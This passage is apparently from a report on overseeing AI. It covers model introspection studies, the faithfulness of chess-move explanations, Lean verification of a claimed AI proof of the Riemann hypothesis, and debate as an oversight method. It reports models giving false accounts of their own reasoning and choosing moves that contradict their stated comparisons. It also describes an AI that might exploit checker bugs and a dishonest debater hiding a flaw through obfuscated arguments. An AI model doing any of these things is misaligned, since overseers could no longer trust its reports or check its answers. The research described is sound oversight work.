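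Other apparent successes need no access to internal states. A model can seem to detect its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and that a different model can guess the temperature just as well from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged self-knowledge mixed. In one study it cites, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

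In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of the computation in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, they showed no ability to tell, scoring 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet probes detected the change in two of the models with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was present but didn't show up in their answers. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported less confidence when Ferrara had altered it.

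A model can also correctly report a disturbance in its own activity without being able to inspect the rest of its computation, because some disturbances leave a trace that is easy to read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activity on one of them, and asked which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing, but only 37.7% when they made the disturbance a few layers later. A simple probe scored 99.1%, and a probe scored 37.2% even before the model had any training, when its weights were random.

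None of these experiments asked a model how it had calculated something. Researchers could test such an account by swapping the "6 and 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for another and asking the model again how it got its answer. If it still described the textbook method of carrying, that would show that its account didn't depend on the calculation it was supposed to describe.

### Training models to report accurately

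If models explain themselves badly because nobody trained them to describe their own workings, training might help. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the characters, then asked about the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For choices that relied on preferences the researchers had not instilled, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers leave open whether the models introspect. Training on choices may instead have left them with a disposition to state the right weights.

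Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside a model. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices but never on reports. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

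They then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, each pair with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two patterns of components averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same. A developer might use a low overlap as a warning that a model's reports aren't based on how it makes its decisions. So far, the evidence comes from one narrow kind of choice.

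Training a model on correct reports can also teach it a shortcut. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed the value directly, reports about the later layers were often no better than chance. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually went with it, so they could miss a change to the value alone. Training on randomly changed values largely fixed this and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The improvement did not extend to neurons or layers that the researchers had left out of the training.

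*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) is the closest attempt at explaining method. They trained models to describe what internal features represent, to predict how replacing part of the model's activity would change an answer, and to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change it. The table shows how often predictions about one model, Qwen3-8B, were exactly right.

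| Model making the prediction | After replacing internal activity | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training greatly improved the explanations, and a model learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. The questions about hints concern only an influence on the answer. Those about replaced activity concern the model's workings, but each reply describes the effect of one small intervention, for instance that the model would now answer "Italy" instead of "France". Someone would still have to combine many such replies into an account like "I estimated 92 and found that the sum ends in 5." The trained models also describe Qwen3-8B as it was before it learned to explain. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases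 people must always check such explanations by more rigorous methods.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible explanations of their own behaviour without knowing its real causes. In later experiments on choice blindness, experimenters swapped the option people had chosen for another. People failed to notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Singh and colleagues cite this research as a reason for caution about models that seem to know themselves.

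A model's false account of its method, such as the one about carrying, needn't be a lie. It would also be unreasonable to expect a model to know itself perfectly when people don't. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and those they actually use is about 0.80, only slightly above the figures for their trained models.

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper carries the 1, and the paper shows it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described the same steps, but the trace showed others. A model that writes out its working before it answers is more like the person with the paper, though an overseer should still check that the answer depends on the working. One way is to change the carried 1 to a 0 and see whether the answer drops from 95 to 85.

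Human fallibility is also a poor reason to rely on a model's account when better evidence is available. As Ferrara points out, researchers who have a model's weights can set a particular internal state in the model and then ask about it, which no experimenter can do with a person. An overseer can reasonably ask a developer for such tests.

In the meantime, people are likely to trust models' explanations too much. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people found these explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong (*From Plausible to Actionable*). They suggest treating a model's self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate rather than a report of how the model decided. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply would be acceptable by that standard if it had begun "You can check this by adding the ones" instead of "I added the ones".

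## Testing language models that explain chess moves

Explanations of chess moves are easier to check than most of what language models write. Anyone can compare an explanation with the board to see whether it puts the pieces on the right squares, and the rules determine whether its moves are legal. An engine can test whether its lines of play are sound, and a reader can see whether it gives reasons for the move the model chose. But an explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong about why the model chose the move, because the board doesn't show the model's reasons.

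### Giving a language model an engine's knowledge

Older language models often made basic errors when they explained chess moves without help. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five experienced players to rate comments on 50 moves from online games. When GPT-4o wrote the comments alone, the error rate for illegal moves and non-existent pieces was 46%. Giving it an engine's evaluation of the move lowered this to 28%.

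The researchers then took named concepts, such as king safety, from Stockfish 8 and trained a simple classifier to find each one in the last shared layer of a Leela network. For each move, they gave GPT-4o the concepts that changed most between the positions before and after it. The error rate for illegal moves and missing pieces fell to 20%. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness rose from 0.36 for GPT-4o alone to 0.60, close to the 0.62 for comments people posted online. But the error rate for long-term advantages stayed at 28%, so the concepts helped mostly with what is visible on the board.

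This system comments on a move but doesn't explain why anyone chose it. The moves came from games between people, so Leela didn't choose them. Even for Leela's own moves, a rise in king safety would show only what the move did, because many moves that make the king safer are played for other reasons.

An engine's text output also leaves out much of what its network has computed. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission by training two versions of a language model in the same way. Both could query Leela about any position and received a short list of its top moves with their probabilities and values. One version, LLAMIA, also received 32 extra tokens computed from the activity in Leela's second-to-last layer. A language model judging commentary on whole games scored LLAMIA 0.75 and the text-only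 version 0.40. Twelve skilled players preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72% of 180 comparisons, and its lead was larger for insight than for accuracy.

Harini and colleagues call this loss "verbalization debt" and consider it a basic limit of passing an engine's knowledge through words. Their comparison doesn't establish such a limit, because the text-only version received only about 150 tokens per query and a fuller report might have narrowed the gap. Their control is more convincing. When they shuffled LLAMIA's extra tokens, its performance fell back towards that of the text-only version, so its output depends on the content of Leela's activity. This doesn't show that any particular sentence of the commentary describes what Leela computed.

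### How QUEEN learned to explain

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a system that chooses a move and explains it in the same answer. QUEEN joins a Leela network to SmolLM3, a small general language model with almost no chess training. Connecting layers let the language model use Leela's activity for all 64 squares as it writes. The system has about 4 billion parameters.

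At first the language model couldn't use this activity, so the researchers trained the connecting layers on questions about the board while leaving both networks unchanged. The questions first covered where the pieces stand, then legal moves, captures and checks, and later the position after up to eight further moves. The system answered between 96% and nearly 100% of new questions correctly, depending on the type. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model from OpenAI, then supplied sample explanations, and the researchers kept 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. They counted a move as a mistake if, according to Stockfish, it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

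The resulting model wrote fluently but often recommended poor or illegal moves. To improve it, the researchers ran seven rounds of search and training. In each round, they did the following for each starting position.

1. The model explains the position and names three promising moves.
2. It then explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the program starts again from that position.
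3. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the starting position, with instructions to add no ideas of its own.
4. The program finds the first point where the merged line of play differs from the model's original line, and discards the explanation if Stockfish rates the merged line's move there as worse.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 in each round.

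If the model rates the three resulting positions at −0.5, +0.2 and +1.0 pawns from the opponent's side, the merged explanation must recommend the move that leads to −0.5, because that position is the worst for the opponent. This is minimax one move deep, with a written explanation attached to each position. Each round starts from a model that has learned from the previous round, so its ratings can reflect search from earlier rounds. AlphaZero learned from its own searches in much the same way, but it learned to produce only numbers, without explanations.

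The model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. In the same test, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730 on Lichess. Each estimate comes from only 32 games. If the players were evenly matched and no games were drawn, the typical error would be about 60 points, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round may have been chance. The lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is far too large to be chance.

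### What QUEEN's scores measure

Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by accuracy, substantiation and coherence. Accuracy is the quality of the recommended move, which they measure by playing strength. Substantiation is whether the supporting line of play is free of mistakes. For coherence, GPT-5.6-Sol rated the prose from 1 to 5 with the help of Stockfish's analysis, giving separate scores for the choice of lines, the use of chess concepts and the fluency of the writing. The table shows some of the results. Its two middle columns cover 1,000 positions from ordinary games.

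| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Use of chess concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |

In about 30% of these positions, QUEEN recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a later mistake. A player can usually trust the move but may learn something false by studying the line to see why the move works.

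QUEEN's low score for concepts suggests that its prose is unreliable too. On the judge's scale, a 3 already means serious errors about patterns and themes. The exact gap between models is uncertain because the judge was one of the models compared and rated its own explanations highest, but a reader can find such errors without a judge. One of QUEEN's published explanations says that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The same explanation counts having both bishops as an advantage for Black, although White also has both. Stockfish can reject a bad line of play, but nothing in the process checks statements like the one about the knight. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions survive the merging step and pass into the next round.

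None of the three measures tests whether an explanation is faithful. If a grandmaster kept QUEEN's moves and lines but rewrote the prose around them, accuracy and substantiation would stay the same and coherence would probably rise, even though the grandmaster would know nothing about how QUEEN had chosen the moves.

The researchers worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's preferred move and invent an explanation for it. They tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. QUEEN is therefore not just copying Leela, but it could still be choosing its own move first and finding reasons afterwards.

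The training gives some reason to suspect this. The model that merges the three explanations is instructed to choose which move to recommend from the numbers alone, even if the prose makes another move sound better. QUEEN therefore learns from explanations whose reasons were fitted to a move already chosen from the numbers.

Those explanations at least describe positions that the search examined. QUEEN runs no such search when someone uses it. It may write that an alternative is worse because of a certain reply without having worked out that reply, or it may have worked it out internally, since Leela's network contains learned look-ahead that QUEEN could draw on. Readers couldn't tell which from the text, because it would be the same in both cases.

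The training turns an engine's knowledge into short explanations of answers that a player can question and check. Anyone can try the alternative moves QUEEN mentions on a board and see whether the replies it gives refute them. These explanations may be enough for a player who wants to improve, but an overseer who wants to know how QUEEN arrives at its answers needs more.

### Guessing the move from the explanation

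If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to work out the move from it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. For each puzzle, GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained a move once in each of three styles. Parfenova masked the names of moves in the explanations, then gave each explanation and its position to a model that had to guess the move.

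When GPT-4.1-mini was also the guesser, it recovered the move it had chosen from 38–40% of its explanations, depending on the style, but recovered the correct move from only 6–9%. It had chosen the correct move in only 7–9.5% of cases, which helps explain the low second figure. Most of its explanations were therefore for a wrong move, and about half of its moves were illegal. The gap between the two figures shows that an explanation can point clearly to a move even when the move is bad.

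The explanations may also have contributed little to the 38% to 40%. A model that reads its own explanation might guess the move simply because it would choose the same one again. When other models guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move, the success rate fell to about 7% for Llama-3.3-70B and to between 6% and 10% for Qwen3-32B. Parfenova ran further controls with these two models on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often they guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move.

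| What the guesser saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The board alone | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The board and the masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The board and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the useful information was therefore in the names of the moves. The masked explanations helped so little that the improvement could be due to chance. However, more than half of the guessers' replies to the masked explanations named no usable move and were counted as wrong, so some of the low rates reflect weak guessers rather than empty explanations.

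Irrelevant explanations made a model worse at finding the correct move. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank every legal move. Given only the board, it ranked the correct move in its top three in 42% of the puzzles used for the short style. This fell to 26% when it was also given a short explanation of a different puzzle. Familiar chess terms could also mislead. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was much easier to recover when the explanation mentioned a typical idea such as the opposition (55% against 26%), but the move was hardly more likely to be correct (14% against 11%).

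The models in this study are much weaker at chess than QUEEN, and most are older and smaller than the general models QUEEN was compared with, so their rates can't be applied to QUEEN. The test itself could be used on QUEEN, but Parfenova describes it as a stand-in for faithfulness, not direct evidence of how a model decided. "The rook has to guard the back rank" might pass by identifying the move perfectly, even if the model chose the move for another reason. "I wanted a safer king" might be the real reason and still fail because it fits five different moves.

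### Making the prose agree with the move

Training can also make a model's choices less consistent with its reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to compare several candidate moves, estimate a win rate for each and then choose one. They then rewarded the models only for choosing good moves. One model, based on Llama, improved from finding the best move in 22% of positions to finding it in 54%. But the share of answers in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 98% to 31%, so in most cases someone reading its comparison would have expected a different move.

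The researchers fixed this by also rewarding the model for accurate claims that a program could check, such as whether a move captures a piece, and for win rates close to Stockfish's. The model then played equally well and chose the move it rated highest 98.5% of the time. These changes make its explanations more accurate and more useful, but they don't show that the model chose its moves by comparing win rates. It could settle on a move first and then write the highest win rate beside it.

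The choice of training examples also affects whether a model's reasoning matches its move. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one version of a model to name the best move immediately and another to give a whole line of play. After further training with rewards, both played well, but the first often gave reasoning unconnected to its move, while the second's reasoning mostly agreed with its move. The researchers call this agreement faithfulness, but another language model judged it from the text alone, so it is closer to the consistency that Kim, Wang and colleagues measured.

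They also tried training on text describing a real alpha-beta search, including which moves were rejected and why, but this made the model play worse. To see how predictable the text was, they trained a small model on it. That model learned to predict 71% of the text with near certainty, mainly the stock phrases. The moves and evaluations remained hard to predict, so it is evidently much easier for a model to learn the wording of a search than to learn how to search.

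### Testing the decision itself

To find out whether a model's reasons influenced its move, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the move changes. Kshirsagar (2026) did this in *The Weight of Silence* with a chess model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Replacing those numbers with a fixed list or adding random noise to them made no measurable difference to how often the model played legal moves. The specific numbers therefore seem to have mattered little, although training with this kind of reasoning had improved the model.

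A similar test on QUEEN could replace the text it writes before naming its move. In the published example about the knight on f8, however, that text only describes the position in general terms. QUEEN then names its move, queen to c2, and afterwards gives its reasons and the case against the alternatives. Since a language model writes from left to right, those later sentences can't have influenced the choice. They could be true only if they report something QUEEN had already computed, so researchers would have to look for that computation inside the model.

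QUEEN's design makes this easier than usual, because its language model receives the position only through Leela. In the same example, QUEEN rejects a pawn advance to e4 partly because a black knight could later jump to g4 and attack a bishop. Researchers could set up a second board with White's h-pawn on h3, where it guards g4. They could then run QUEEN on the original board but replace Leela's activity for g4 with the activity from the second board, much as Jenner and colleagues did with h4. If the knight's jump counted against the advance to e4, that move should become more likely. Replacing the activity for squares that play no part in the explanation should have less effect.

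The comparison would be informative across several hundred positions, but a single position would prove little because Leela may spread the information about g4 over several squares. If the squares that QUEEN's explanations rely on mattered no more than the others, its reasons would be arguments for its moves rather than reports of how it chose them.

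## Checking an answer that nobody can explain

People may be able to find out whether an answer is right even when nobody can explain it. A program can check every step of a proof. Two AI systems can argue about the answer while a person judges one disputed point. People can also go by how often the system has been right before. Each of these methods works only for certain kinds of question.

### The Riemann hypothesis

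On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. Many mathematicians regarded the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function. When the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

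Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This limits how much the distribution of prime numbers can differ from what is expected, as Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, which is 3,104 fewer than a standard formula predicts. The hypothesis implies that the formula can't be off by more than about 92,000 at that point.

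The proof is much harder to understand than the statement. Alpöge published it only as code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the release has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years.

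Even so, mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. Yates compares the event to AlphaGo's move 37, but in 2016 people had no way to settle how good that move was. Mathematicians could confirm that Alpöge's proof was correct because Lean can check a proof without anyone having to follow the argument.

### What Lean checks

A mathematician or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code in Lean. A small core program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. For example, it can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by unfolding the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides are the same expression. The kernel doesn't use any information about how somebody found the proof, so the check is the same whether Claude reached it by insight or after millions of failed attempts.

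People still have to make sure that the kernel has checked the right thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to do this eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the four questions: whether the formal statement matches the one people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

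The formal statement can be wrong in small ways. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n$ at least 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If a programmer had required $n$ to be at least 3 and less than 3, no such $n$ would exist, and a one-line proof would pass every check without establishing anything about Fermat's theorem.

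Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on one written by Alpöge or Claude. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this statement. It has to exclude the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point $s = 1$, where the zeta function is infinite, because every function in Lean must have some value everywhere. Experts had read the statement carefully before there was any proof to fit it to. Two comparison programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

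Other statements are much harder to read. In the same year, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. An overseer faces the same difficulty whenever an AI system writes both the question and the answer in a formal language.

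A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Checking the code also does not verify a written account of the same result. According to Torres's summary, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the theorem can be correct while the written explanation is wrong. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct sum, 95, but its explanation that it had carried the 1 was wrong.

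The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs too. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, meaning one that could let the kernel accept a false proof. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find and use such a bug. Volunteers therefore ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. The volunteers ran these checks on an export that contained only the raw proof, so that hidden code in the files couldn't interfere.

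Some of the longest checks were still running when the two communities declared their "full confidence" on 21 November. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a run at the University of Waterloo in which Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files and an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

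This kind of checking works only if people can state the question exactly, in terms they can verify for themselves, and somebody finds a proof. Few practical questions meet that standard. Outside mathematics, a formal proof also covers only a model of the world. A program can prove that the hospital robot's route works on its map, but somebody still has to check whether the corridor is closed.

### Correct but not yet understood

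A formal proof is a complete answer explanation, since it justifies the theorem down to the axioms. It has the same weakness as an endgame table, because a reader can verify any part of it without learning the idea behind it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can grasp its ideas, discuss them and use them elsewhere. A proof also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, they say, because in principle people can go through the steps themselves, but nobody can do that with 17 million lines.

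Their argument is weaker on whether to believe the theorem. Rubinstein didn't have to take Alpöge's word for the proof, but he did have to trust the checkers and the hardware. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians regularly use results from outside their expertise without checking them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cares most about the reliability of mathematics, and a machine-checked proof serves that aim better than most readable proofs.

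A second proof, released on the same day, was easy for experts to read but incorrect, unlike Alpöge's, which they could rely on but not read. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages by hand over many years, and a colleague published the draft a year earlier than planned. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

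De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what mathematicians want from a proof besides certainty. Three months before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao raised the same problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He asked what should happen when a long AI-generated proof is verified but nobody understands it, "not even the humans who prompted the tool". He proposed giving more credit for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, reviewing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. On the day of the release, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. He put a readable proof about fluid flow, which also had a Lean version, first and the Riemann proof last.

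Tao warns that a polished explanation can hide the difficulty of an argument. If a text presents routine and hard steps as equally easy, the reader can't tell where the key idea is. Human authors tend to struggle visibly at the hard steps, which helps the reader more than a smooth account would.

### What people have worked out since

Within days, mathematicians had an outline that a non-specialist can partly follow. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind.

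The estimate bounds certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers from above by $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout the range from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $Y$ arbitrarily large. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the sums would swing by amounts that grow like $x^{0.6}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound grows only like $x^{0.59}$, so the swings would eventually exceed it. Because the bound applies only from above and only in some ranges, a further argument has to show that the swings would break it there. The same reasoning excludes every zero with a real part above 1/2.

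Zeros with a real part below 1/2 don't need to be ruled out separately. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero with real part 0.4, for example, with one whose real part is 0.6. Since none of the zeros in question has a real part above 1/2, none can have a real part below it, so they all lie on the line.

That summary is faithful to the proof's structure but leaves out why the estimate holds. The estimate depends on chains of theta lifts, operations that convert highly symmetric functions of one kind into another. For a sum of length $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ links. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge crediting Claude with suggesting that length. Each link imitates a technique from an older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge then asks "what else could it be?" That may be enough for a few experts, much as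 "White has the opposition" is enough for a chess grandmaster, but everyone else still needs to see the steps worked out.

Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. Another mathematician, Jimmie Adriazola, wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. Both texts are more useful than a summary that hides the gaps, because readers can see exactly where understanding stops.

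On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The team also made an edition for readers, which is about four times as long as the compact one. The first proof was therefore so long largely because of how Alpöge and Claude wrote it. Overseers should likewise be wary of concluding that an answer has no short explanation just because its first justification was very long.

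There are still reasons to expect slow progress on the ideas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares finding a proof to searching a tree of possible arguments, and suggests that an AI system trained on every field can search more widely than a person. He sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12 by his measure, and in 29% of cases where one step used another, the two came from different fields. The sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, so the figures are rough. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) provides more systematic evidence by comparing the results that proofs cite. Separate AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and the gap between AI and human proofs was more likely to appear for theorems with more complex proofs.

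People can also build on a proof before they understand all of it. Within ten days, Axiom extended the method to the Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the extension still assumes three published theorems without proving them. This somewhat weakens the claim that an unreadable proof is useless to mathematics.

### Judging one disputed line

The answers to most questions people ask AI systems have no formal proof. For these, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed another method in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two systems, each trained to win, give competing answers and take turns arguing, and a person who knows less than either decides which one wins. The researchers hoped that lying would usually be harder than exposing a lie, so telling the truth would be the best strategy.

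The judge needs to see very little, as the small search tree from the beginning shows. In that tree, A leads to 3 or 5 and B leads to 2 or 9. Suppose an honest system claims that the player can get at least 3. It supports this by choosing A, and the other system picks the reply. The judge looks only at the position they reach, which is worth 3 or 5, so the claim holds either way.

Suppose a dishonest system claims that the player can get at least 4. If the dishonest system chooses A, the honest system picks the reply that leads to 3. If it chooses B, the honest system picks the one that leads to 2. The judge sees a value below 4 and rejects the claim. In each debate, the judge examines one final position out of four. In a chess tree ten half-moves deep, the judge would examine one out of nearly 2.8 quadrillion.

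That single position is informative only because each side chose its moves to win, so the judge can assume the loser had nothing better. If the dishonest system chose B and the honest one carelessly picked the reply worth 9, the judge would accept a false claim. The two systems therefore have to be about equally good at finding each other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues also described the gain in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This larger class includes many questions about who wins a game, where a written proof would have to cover a huge number of moves the opponent could make in reply.

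Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters couldn't change the pixels they revealed, so all the evidence was true.

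*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit with language models. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Here too, the debaters could not fake their evidence. A judge settling a dispute about whether a Go position "feels" good for Black has no comparable evidence to check.

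### When neither side can find the flaw

An honest system may detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the false step. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) identifies this as a serious problem for debate. A dishonest system can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate, then ask its opponent to name the false step.

Suppose a dishonest system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The system splits the possible factors up to the square root into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The honest system knows that the number isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without finding a factor, but it can't tell which half contains the factor. It has to guess which claim to dispute, and the dishonest system then splits that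 half in two again. The honest system has about a one in a thousand chance of guessing right for ten rounds in a row. After one wrong guess, all the claims still under discussion are true, so the judge sides with the dishonest system.

In this example, the honest system could show the judge the quick test, but many hard questions have no such test. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because a sound argument about a hard question may look exactly like one with a hidden flaw.

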